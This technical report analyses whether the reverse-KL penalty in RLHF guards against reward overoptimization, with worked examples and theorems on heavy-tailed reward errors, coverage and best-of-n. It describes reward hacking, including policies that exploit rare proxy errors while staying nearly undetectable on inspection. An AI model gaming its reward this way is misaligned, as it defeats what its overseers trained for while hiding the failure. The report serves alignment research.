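# Limits of the reverse-KL penalty as protection against reward overoptimization

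## Reward models, the KL penalty and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model that already follows instructions towards responses that people prefer. People, or a stronger model standing in for them, compare pairs of the model's responses. A second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and reinforcement learning then shifts the first model towards responses with high scores. The score is only an estimate of quality, and a model that trains on it for long enough tends to find bad responses that score well. Most implementations therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the starting model. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers disagree about how much safety the penalty provides, partly because they mean different things by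 "safety".

### Fitting a reward model

In this report, a policy π is a language model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers a prompt x with a response y. The reference policy π_ref is the model that tuning starts from.

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade one on an absolute scale. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

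P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Some versions divide the gap by a noise scale, so that a sloppier judge needs a larger difference in quality to choose reliably.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to fit these scores. A small linear layer, added to a language model, maps the model's last internal state to one number. For each pair of a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the training loss is −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)). Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the judges' choices.

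The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) points out that the linear layer also puts no upper limit on the score. Most important for what follows, the loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. A response that this policy produces once in a hundred million samples will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of a hundred thousand pairs, and its score then depends on how the network generalizes.

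### The penalized objective and its solution

Call the learned score the proxy reward, U. The KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With the tuned policy in first place, practitioners call it the reverse KL. It charges the tuned policy for putting probability on responses that the reference makes rare. The forward direction, KL(π_ref‖π), charges it for dropping responses that the reference makes common. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the reverse form. It is easy to estimate: sample a response from the tuned policy and subtract the log-probability that the reference gives it from the log-probability that the tuned policy gives it.

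Training then maximizes

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average under π and β > 0 sets the price of moving. The best policy has a closed form. For one prompt, define Z as the average of exp(U/β) under π_ref, and define a new distribution

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(U(x,y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U = β·log(π_β/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β. The optimum is therefore π_β, which multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its proxy reward over β, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

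A KL budget replaces the price by a cap: maximize E_π[U] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. Mroueh sets the two side by side and shows that the solution has the same exponential form, with β now chosen so that the policy spends the whole budget. (Mroueh's β is the inverse of the one here.)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is vague, B is good, and C is fluent, confident and false. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the reward model, which was trained on few responses like C, scores them 0, 1 and 4. With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.60·e⁰ = 0.60, 0.39·e¹ = 1.06 and 0.01·e⁴ = 0.55. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.21, gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.25, so the probability of C rises from 0.01 to 0.25. The average proxy reward rises from 0.43 to 1.47, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.68 nats. The objective is the new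 average reward minus this divergence, 0.79, which equals log Z.

### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimization

The true reward, V, is how good a response really is, and nobody observes it directly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the reward error. Any proxy can be written this way. Theorems that use this decomposition often also assume that X and V are statistically independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice.

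Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. The term comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for their measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. Gold reward rose and then declined as training continued. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same method with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

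Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is not quite the right target. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and outputs that repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

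The three responses above are enough to produce the effect. Let their true rewards be 0, 1 and −2, so that the reward error is zero on A and B and 6 on C. Lowering β then gives:

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 53.2% | 44.4% | 2.4% | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
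| 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 0.68 | 1.47 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 3.83 | 3.67 | −1.70 |

Light optimization mostly moves probability from A to B, which helps. Stronger optimization moves it to C. Every number here is bounded, so a wrong score on a response that the reference policy rarely gives is enough to cause overoptimization, even without extreme errors.

### Heavy and light tails

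Extreme errors are a separate danger, and the way to describe them is by the upper tail: the probability that a quantity exceeds x, for large x, when responses come from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In words, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A distribution that fails this test is light-tailed.

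Three standard distributions illustrate the test. For an exponential distribution with rate 1, P(X > x) = e^(−x), so the product e^(tx)P(X > x) equals e^((t−1)x). This goes to zero when t is below 1, so the distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal distribution has an even lighter tail, which falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the product goes to zero for every t. A Pareto distribution has P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x above 1 and some a > 0. Because e^(tx) grows faster than any power of x, the product diverges for every t > 0, and the distribution is heavy-tailed. The chance of exceeding 10 is about 10⁻²³ for the standard normal, 1 in 22,000 for the exponential, and 1 in 100 for a Pareto with a = 2.

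The exponential distribution is the dividing line because the normalizing constant Z is an average of exp(U/β). If U is normal under the reference policy, Z is finite for every β. If U is exponential with rate 1, Z is finite only for β above 1. If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the best policy is undefined and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Both light and heavy tails can be classified more finely. A variable is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which makes its tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of distributions with P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K is a scale. The sub-Gaussian case is θ = 2, θ = 1 matches the exponential distribution, and θ below 1 allows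 heavy tails. The Pareto distribution's tails are too heavy to satisfy this bound for any θ > 0.

Strictly speaking, no language model has a heavy-tailed reward, because a finite context window allows only finitely many responses, so their rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues argue that a reward is still heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This seems fair, but it makes heavy-tailedness a matter of degree that has to be measured.

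### Density ratios, divergences and coverage

The density ratio w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is how much more likely the tuned policy makes a response. In the example at β = 1 it is 0.45 for A, 1.2 for B and 25 for C. Many ways of measuring the distance between policies are averages of some function of w. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(w) over responses from the reference policy:

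D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[f(w)].

Choosing f(w) = w·log w gives KL, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, χ². Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of χ², while Mroueh and Zhang and colleagues do not. From here on, this report omits the factor and converts results from papers that include it.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 0 other than 1, is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1))·log E_ref[w^α].

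The Rényi divergence of order α tends to KL as α tends to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α tends to infinity. It never decreases as α increases, so KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), and a cap on χ² also caps KL.

The reverse does not hold, since a small KL divergence still allows a very large density ratio. If a response has reference probability one in a million and the tuned policy gives it 1% of the time, keeping everything else in proportion, its density ratio is 10,000. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, about the same as for the policy with β = 2 in the table, because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself and is about 100. Gao and colleagues warned that very small but well-aimed changes could alter behaviour a great deal while keeping the KL divergence small.

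Chi-squared also has a meaning in terms of data. The coverage coefficient of a policy is its average density ratio,

C^π = E_π[w] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

If a policy always gives a response that has probability p under the reference policy, its coverage coefficient is 1/p, which is also the average number of reference samples needed to see that response once. The coefficient measures how well data from the reference policy represent the behaviour of π. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself. In the example, the policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 2.6, and the policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 100.

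Heavy-tailed reward errors and poor coverage cause different failures. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a very high average proxy reward by giving responses with extreme scores slightly more often, which barely increases the KL divergence. When coverage is poor, the reward model is wrong about responses that were rare in its training data, and a policy that shifts toward those responses performs badly even if every reward lies between 0 and 1.

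### Three meanings of protection

A claim that the KL penalty protects against overoptimization can mean at least three things.

One protection a KL budget can offer is a cap on proxy gain, the increase in E[U] over the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, bounding the KL divergence bounds the expected proxy reward, and the maximum gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. For sub-Gaussian rewards, Mroueh shows that the gain is at most √(2σ²·KL). The cap leaves open whether the gain comes from the true reward V or the error X.

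Another is that the tuned policy should earn no less true reward than the reference, or not much less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this threshold. They argue that any definition needs one, since a mediocre result is not yet hacking. They also require a reasonable proxy, meaning one that correlates positively with true reward under the reference policy. Without this condition, the definition would wrongly count optimizing the negative of the true reward as hacking. The three-response proxy meets the condition, with a correlation of 0.46. At β = 1 it is hacked in their sense, since true reward has fallen from 0.37 to −0.01. At β = 2 true reward is past its peak but still just above the reference, so the policy is overoptimized but not hacked.

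The most demanding requirement is a comparison guarantee, which says that the tuned policy should do nearly as well as any alternative that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues ask for this with the number of preference comparisons depending only on the alternative's coverage coefficient, a property called single-policy concentrability. The weaker all-policy version depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced, which for a language model may be very badly covered. Since the reference policy counts as a well-covered alternative to itself, a comparison guarantee implies an approximate floor, but a floor does not imply a comparison guarantee. In the example, no value of β lifts true reward above about 0.40, while always answering B would earn 1. More preference comparisons could correct the score of C, and the guarantee concerns how many are needed.

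Arguments for and against the KL penalty often address different guarantees. In the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues construct, the cap fails and proxy reward grows without limit. True reward may still end up close to the reference policy's, in which case the floor holds. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which rules out unlimited proxy reward, but they object that KL-penalized training can still miss a good policy that the data would have supported. Both criticisms can be right, and answering one does not answer the other.

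## The case that a KL budget protects true reward

A KL budget limits how far true reward can fall, however bad the proxy is. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about the reward error or the training algorithm, but at typical budgets the limit is often too loose to be useful. If the error is well behaved, true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but this stronger result needs an independence assumption that real reward models probably violate.

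### A limit on the fall in true reward

The proof starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the response for which e^h has a finite average under the reference policy,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[e^h].

To see why, let π_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref·e^h. Expanding the definition of KL gives

KL(π‖π_h) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[h] + log E_ref[e^h],

and a KL divergence is never negative.

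Mroueh uses this inequality to cap the gain in reward, and it works just as well for a fall in true reward. Suppose V is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² under the reference policy, and take h = −λ(V − E_ref[V]) for some λ > 0. The logarithm is then at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

E_ref[V] − E_π[V] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, so

E_ref[V] − E_π[V] ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

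If V always lies in an interval of length R, it is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, and the limit becomes R·√(KL/2). Pinsker's inequality also leads to this limit, because it implies that the probabilities two distributions assign to any event differ by at most √(KL/2).

These limits depend only on the tails of V, not on U or X, and the limit on a fall depends only on the lower tail. They therefore hold even if the error is heavy-tailed, depends on V, or is chosen by an adversary. The limit cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the optimal policy reaches it exactly when V is normal and the proxy is −V.

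### How much the limit is worth

With σ = 1 and a KL budget of 10 nats, true reward can fall by at most √20, or about 4.5. If V is normal, only about one reference response in 250,000 is that far below average, so the bound still allows a policy whose typical response is terrible.

When V has range 1, a budget of 0.02 nats limits the fall in average true reward to 0.1. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, the whole range, so budgets of 2 nats or more guarantee nothing. This is mostly due to KL itself and only slightly due to looseness in the proof. Restricting a policy to a set of responses with reference probability p takes log(1/p) nats, so 2 nats is enough to restrict it to the worst 13.5% of responses. If those are worth 0 and all others are worth 1, average true reward drops from 0.865 to 0. With 10 nats, a policy can be restricted to a set that the reference policy hits once in 22,000 samples.

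In the three-response example from the previous section, V has range 3. At β = 1, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.68 nats, so expected V can fall by at most 1.75. It actually falls by 0.38. At β = 0.5, the limit exceeds the range of V.

The KL budget is usually an average over prompts, so the guarantee usually holds only on average too. A policy can meet an average budget of 0.1 nats while diverging from the reference policy by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the rest.

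The limit grows faster with KL if V has a fatter lower tail. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between normal and exponential, Mroueh finds a limit of √(2σ²·KL) + c·KL, where c is a scale parameter. For an exponential tail with rate 1, σ and c both equal 1, so the limit at 10 nats is 14.5. The actual worst case is 12.6, nearly three times the worst case for a normal tail.

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues caps the gains for light-tailed rewards in general. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality shows why, since it gives a finite limit whenever e^(λV) has a finite average for some λ > 0, and light-tailed variables meet that condition apart from pathological cases. Applied to −V, the theorem limits how far V can fall. But if V has a heavy lower tail, because a few rare responses do enormous harm, no budget above zero limits the fall, because the construction that Kwa and colleagues use to make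 proxy reward grow without limit also works on −V.

Assuming a bounded V seems fair for ratings of chat responses. It is less obviously fair for a system that acts in the world, where the harm from one bad action can far exceed the benefit of a good one.

### When true reward rises

People tune a model to improve it, so they want more than a limit on the damage. By Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, if X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. X and V must also be independent, a condition that appears in the paper's discussion but not in the theorem's statement.

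The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the factor exp(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, which is the same as if training had used the true reward with the same β. The error therefore adds to the KL divergence but cannot lower true reward. As β falls, exp(V/β) gives increasing weight to larger values of V.

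Suppose true reward V and error X are independent standard normal variables. Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(v/β) moves its mean to 1/β, leaves its variance unchanged and adds 1/(2β²) nats of KL divergence. This happens to both variables, so the total KL divergence is 1/β². A budget of 4 nats corresponds to β = 0.5. True reward and error each rise by 2, so proxy reward rises by 4. Using all 4 nats on V alone would have raised it by 2.8.

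A noisier proxy yields less true reward for the same KL budget. If the proxy's error X has a standard deviation of 3, then 4 nats raises proxy reward by 8.9 and true reward by only 0.9, though true reward keeps rising with further optimization.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless too. When U and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ, true reward changes by ρσ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of V. If ρ is positive, true reward rises at every budget. At ρ = −1, the formula gives the worst case from the Donsker-Varadhan argument.

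### Exponential tails

Theorem 4's tail condition is too weak. An exponential error with rate 1 counts as light-tailed, but the penalized objective has no maximum when β ≤ 1, so there is no optimal policy whose limit can be taken as β approaches 0.

Suppose true reward V is standard normal and the error X is exponential with rate 1, independent of V. At β = 1.1, true reward has risen by 0.91 and the error by 10, with a KL divergence of 8 nats. With normal errors, the same divergence would have raised true reward by 2.8. Unlike a penalty, a KL budget has a best policy at every size, but a larger budget only brings β closer to 1. True reward therefore never rises by more than 1, and nearly all the extra budget is used to increase the error.

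The theorem holds if the moment generating function of X, the average of exp(tX), is finite for every t > 0. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition. In their Theorem 6, Kwa and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a simpler model of optimization that keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. There they impose a stricter condition of this kind, that the chance that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows, which rules out the exponential distribution.

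### Errors that depend on true reward

The independence assumption is the more serious problem. Assuming only that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Let the true reward V be standard normal. Let the error X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

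Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, because a standard deviation of 2 produces extreme values far more often than a standard deviation of 1. However high the threshold, selection yields middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average of V approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1, which is one standard deviation of V, because responses with higher V within the interval need a smaller error to reach the threshold. Either way, removing the error from the best responses caps the average, which would rise without limit if errors were independent of V.

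A small change makes the outcome much worse. Put the same errors on responses with V between −3 and −2 and nowhere else. Only 2% of reference responses lie there, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.96. Yet true reward under the optimal KL-penalized policy first rises and then collapses, as the last column shows:

| β | Independent error | Error only for V in [−1, 1] | Error only for V in [−3, −2] |
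|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.63 | −1.92 |
| limit as β → 0 | unlimited | 1 | −2 |

Every error in this table has variance 4 where it occurs, averages zero at each value of V and has a moment generating function that is finite everywhere. The proxy in the last column also correlates with true reward strongly enough to meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reasonable. At β = 0.33 the KL divergence is 21 nats, which would permit a fall of 6.5, so the collapse is within the limit.

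The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so they suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward decline. This seems plausible, because a reward model is likely to make its largest mistakes on odd responses, and odd responses are often bad.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that shows what has to hold in place of independence. Under the optimal policy,

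E_π[V] − E_ref[V] = Cov_ref(V, w), with w = exp(U/β)/Z,

where w is the density ratio and Cov_ref is the covariance under the reference policy. It follows directly from E_π[V] = E_ref[wV] and E_ref[w] = 1. True reward rises exactly when the density ratio, and not merely the proxy, correlates positively with it. Because w is exponential in U, a small β lets the few responses with the highest proxy rewards dominate the covariance. A proxy can therefore correlate well with V over ordinary responses and still lower it.

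The formula needs no samples from a tuned model, so someone with a trusted gold reward could use it to forecast the effect of tuning. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, estimates of the reward gain typically converged with fewer than a thousand reference samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. The forecast is least reliable in the cases that matter most, because a thousand samples will usually miss a response with probability one in a million, even if the optimal policy would favour it.

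Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. When both rewards are bounded, optimizing the proxy instead of V with the same β loses at most a constant times the standard deviation of V times the root-mean-square error of the proxy, both measured under the reference policy. The constant depends on β and must grow exponentially as β falls. This is because an error of size R can attract much of the optimal policy's probability even if it affects only a fraction e^(−R/β) of reference responses, and an error that rare barely changes the root-mean-square error.

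### How tight the square-root law is

The same paper replaces the square-root cap on the gain in optimized reward with an exact expression. At the optimum, U equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. Subtracting its average under π_ref from its average under π gives

E_π[U] − E_ref[U] = β·[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two terms are 0.68 and 0.36, which add up to the gain of 1.04. For normal rewards the two terms are equal and the expression reduces exactly to √(2σ²·KL), so Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate the result when they say it disproves the √KL scaling of earlier work. For other sub-Gaussian rewards, the square root is still a valid upper bound, though the optimum may fall short of it.

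Mroueh extends the cap from proxy to true reward by subtracting a term for overestimation. If the proxy overrates the responses that a policy tuned on V would favour, by an amount that grows at least as fast as δ times that policy's KL divergence, then the gain in true reward is at most √(2σ²·KL) minus δ times that divergence. When the two policies have similar divergences, this cap peaks at σ²/(2δ²) nats and reaches zero at four times that. The cap rises and then falls, as true reward does in overoptimization, but Mroueh assumes the overestimation that makes it fall.

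### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize a proxy involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence has a well-known formula. Rank all responses by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a reference sample's rank u is uniform. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence between the two distributions is

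∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

Many papers treated the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible responses, both equally likely, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time. Its KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers. If no response has reference probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. Mroueh shows that the formula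 is also an upper bound for infinite sets of responses and for rewards that give several responses the same score.

The limit on the fall in true reward requires only an upper bound on the KL. For σ = 1, best-of-16 can lower true reward by at most 1.9, and best-of-1,000 by at most 3.4. Beirami and colleagues also show that the proxy prefers the selected response to a fresh reference sample at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is already 94% for n = 16, so raising n much further adds few wins while the KL bound keeps growing.

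Best-of-n is safer than its KL divergence alone guarantees. It picks from n responses drawn from the reference policy, so it makes no response more than n times as likely as that policy does. If one reference response in a thousand is harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful one at most 1.6% of the time, even when the proxy rates harmful responses highest. Another policy with the same divergence of 1.8 nats could return one 36% of the time.

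KL divergence is also a poor measure of how hard a method has optimized the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safe responses with a 7-billion-parameter model. With n up to 10,000, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at every KL divergence. Even after a search over their settings, PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction as much at the same divergence. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning evidently comes from changes that do not raise the reward, and the limit on the fall in true reward does not account for this.

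The cap on density ratios also protects best-of-n against heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a family of rewards with tail exponent θ, the gain grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). A Pareto reward with a = 2 has tails too heavy for that family, but its expected maximum over a thousand samples is still only about 56. Proxy reward therefore stays finite at every n, whereas a general policy with the same reward tails can raise it without limit on a very small KL budget.

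## The case that heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL budget

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Kwa and colleagues prove this and conclude that a KL budget cannot rule out catastrophic Goodhart, in which proxy reward grows without limit while true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The proof is short and hard to dispute, and critics instead question whether training would ever find such policies and how much harm they would do.

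### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues covers every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Let q be the probability that the reward U exceeds t under the reference policy, and let c be any number. The proof builds a new distribution in which rewards above t have total probability p = c/t. It does this by multiplying the probability of every reward above t by p/q and the probability of every other reward by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

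This moves probability p − q from rewards of at most t to rewards above t, so the mean rises by

(p − q)·(E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t]).

If we shift the scale so that the reference mean is zero, the average above t is more than t and the average below it is less than zero. The second factor, which is the difference between these averages, therefore exceeds t, and the mean rises by at least (c/t − q)·t = c − tq. Because the reference mean is finite, tq goes to zero as t grows, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c.

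The density ratio takes only two values, so the KL divergence has two terms:

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For large t, p is larger than q and the second term is negative, so the divergence is at most p·log(p/q), which is at most (c/t)·log(1/q). A heavy tail means that for every a > 0, q > e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) < a·t, and the KL divergence is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, for any c.

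The same construction fails for lighter tails because of the factor log(1/q). For an exponential reward with rate 1, log(1/q) equals t, so a gain of c requires a KL divergence of about c nats at every large t. For a normal reward, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence required for the same gain rises with t.

As an example, let P(U > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so giving them probability 10/t adds about 15 to the mean:

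| t | P(U > t), reference | P(U > t), tuned | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15.0 | 0.07 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15.0 | 0.01 |

The last column is the sub-Gaussian limit √(2·KL) for a true reward with σ = 1. At t = 100,000, average proxy reward has risen from 1.5 to 16.5, while average true reward has moved by at most 0.07 in either direction. The policy behaves like the reference policy 9,999 times in 10,000, so someone who reads a thousand of its responses has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. (The chi-squared divergence of these policies grows with t instead of shrinking.)

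The gain in proxy reward can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. If p is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, at t = 10¹⁰ proxy reward rises by 150 with a KL divergence of half a millionth of a nat.

### From rewards to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 connects the two by using the facts that adding a token to a text has a deterministic result and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

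The proof multiplies each whole response's reference probability by one of the two factors above, p/q if its reward exceeds t and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the tuned and reference distributions over responses equals the divergence between their reward distributions plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions over responses with the same reward. The second term is zero because responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence over responses is therefore exactly the value given in Theorem 1.

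A language model can produce any distribution over texts by giving each next token its conditional probability given the text so far. The divergence over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average per token is even smaller.

Corollary 1 shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero and whose proxy reward goes to infinity, while their average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Unlike the optimistic result for light tails, this result doesn't require V and X to be independent.

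The theorem does not cover agents in random environments. A trading agent's profits, for example, may be heavy-tailed mostly because of market luck, which the agent's actions cannot make more likely. But the argument should still apply if the agent's own rare actions cause the extreme rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post that presents the same results, gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its wealth that has a tiny chance of hacking its bank account.

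### Larger penalties and smaller budgets

Raising β does not solve the problem. With β = 1,000, the penalty exceeds the gain for the policy at t = 1,000 in the table, but at t = 100,000 the gain is 15 and the penalty is only 2.4. For any β, a larger c can make the gain as large as we like while a high enough t keeps the penalty negligible, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

Shrinking the budget fails for the same reason. Statisticians who study model risk had already met this problem when they asked how large an expected loss could be if the true distribution lay within a given KL divergence of their model. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) showed that even an arbitrarily small KL ball around a heavy-tailed model contains distributions with an infinite mean, and that small balls contain the same kinds of tails as large ones.

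A mixture shows why. It usually draws from the Pareto reward above, but one time in a thousand it draws from a Pareto distribution with P(U > t) = 1/t. That second distribution has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the original is only 0.9 nats. Since KL is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most a thousandth of that, and its mean is still infinite. Drawing from the second distribution even less often would meet a tighter budget and still leave the mean infinite.

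In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n version, a selector picks the best of n responses with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. For Weibull rewards, where P(U > t) = exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the average selected reward grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1), while the KL information that the choice carries about the rewards stays bounded. If the selector uses best-of-n somewhat less often, the information goes to zero and the average reward still diverges.

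### No gain, or a large loss?

Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic" in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the 2023 post in which Thomas and Kwa first described the effect. One commenter pointed out that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might even take the result as proof that the worst case is harmless. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely but does not become worse than an untrained one, and that it is already a bad outcome if alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before.

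The objection is right that Corollary 1 proves only a lack of improvement, since true reward does not fall below the reference policy's level. For a chatbot whose reference policy is already acceptable, this means the training was wasted. The outcome is worse if developers were relying on the training to remove dangerous behaviour, because that behaviour could remain.

That floor disappears if V has a heavy lower tail. When P(V < −t) = t^(−3), for example, the table above applies to −V, and a policy can lower average true reward by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that average true reward could go to minus infinity when V is heavy-tailed.

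Bounding the proxy reward U does not remove this danger, because if the true goal V has a heavy lower tail, the error X = U − V still has a heavy upper tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that the harm from overoptimizing a measure may therefore depend more on the tails of the true goal than on the measure.

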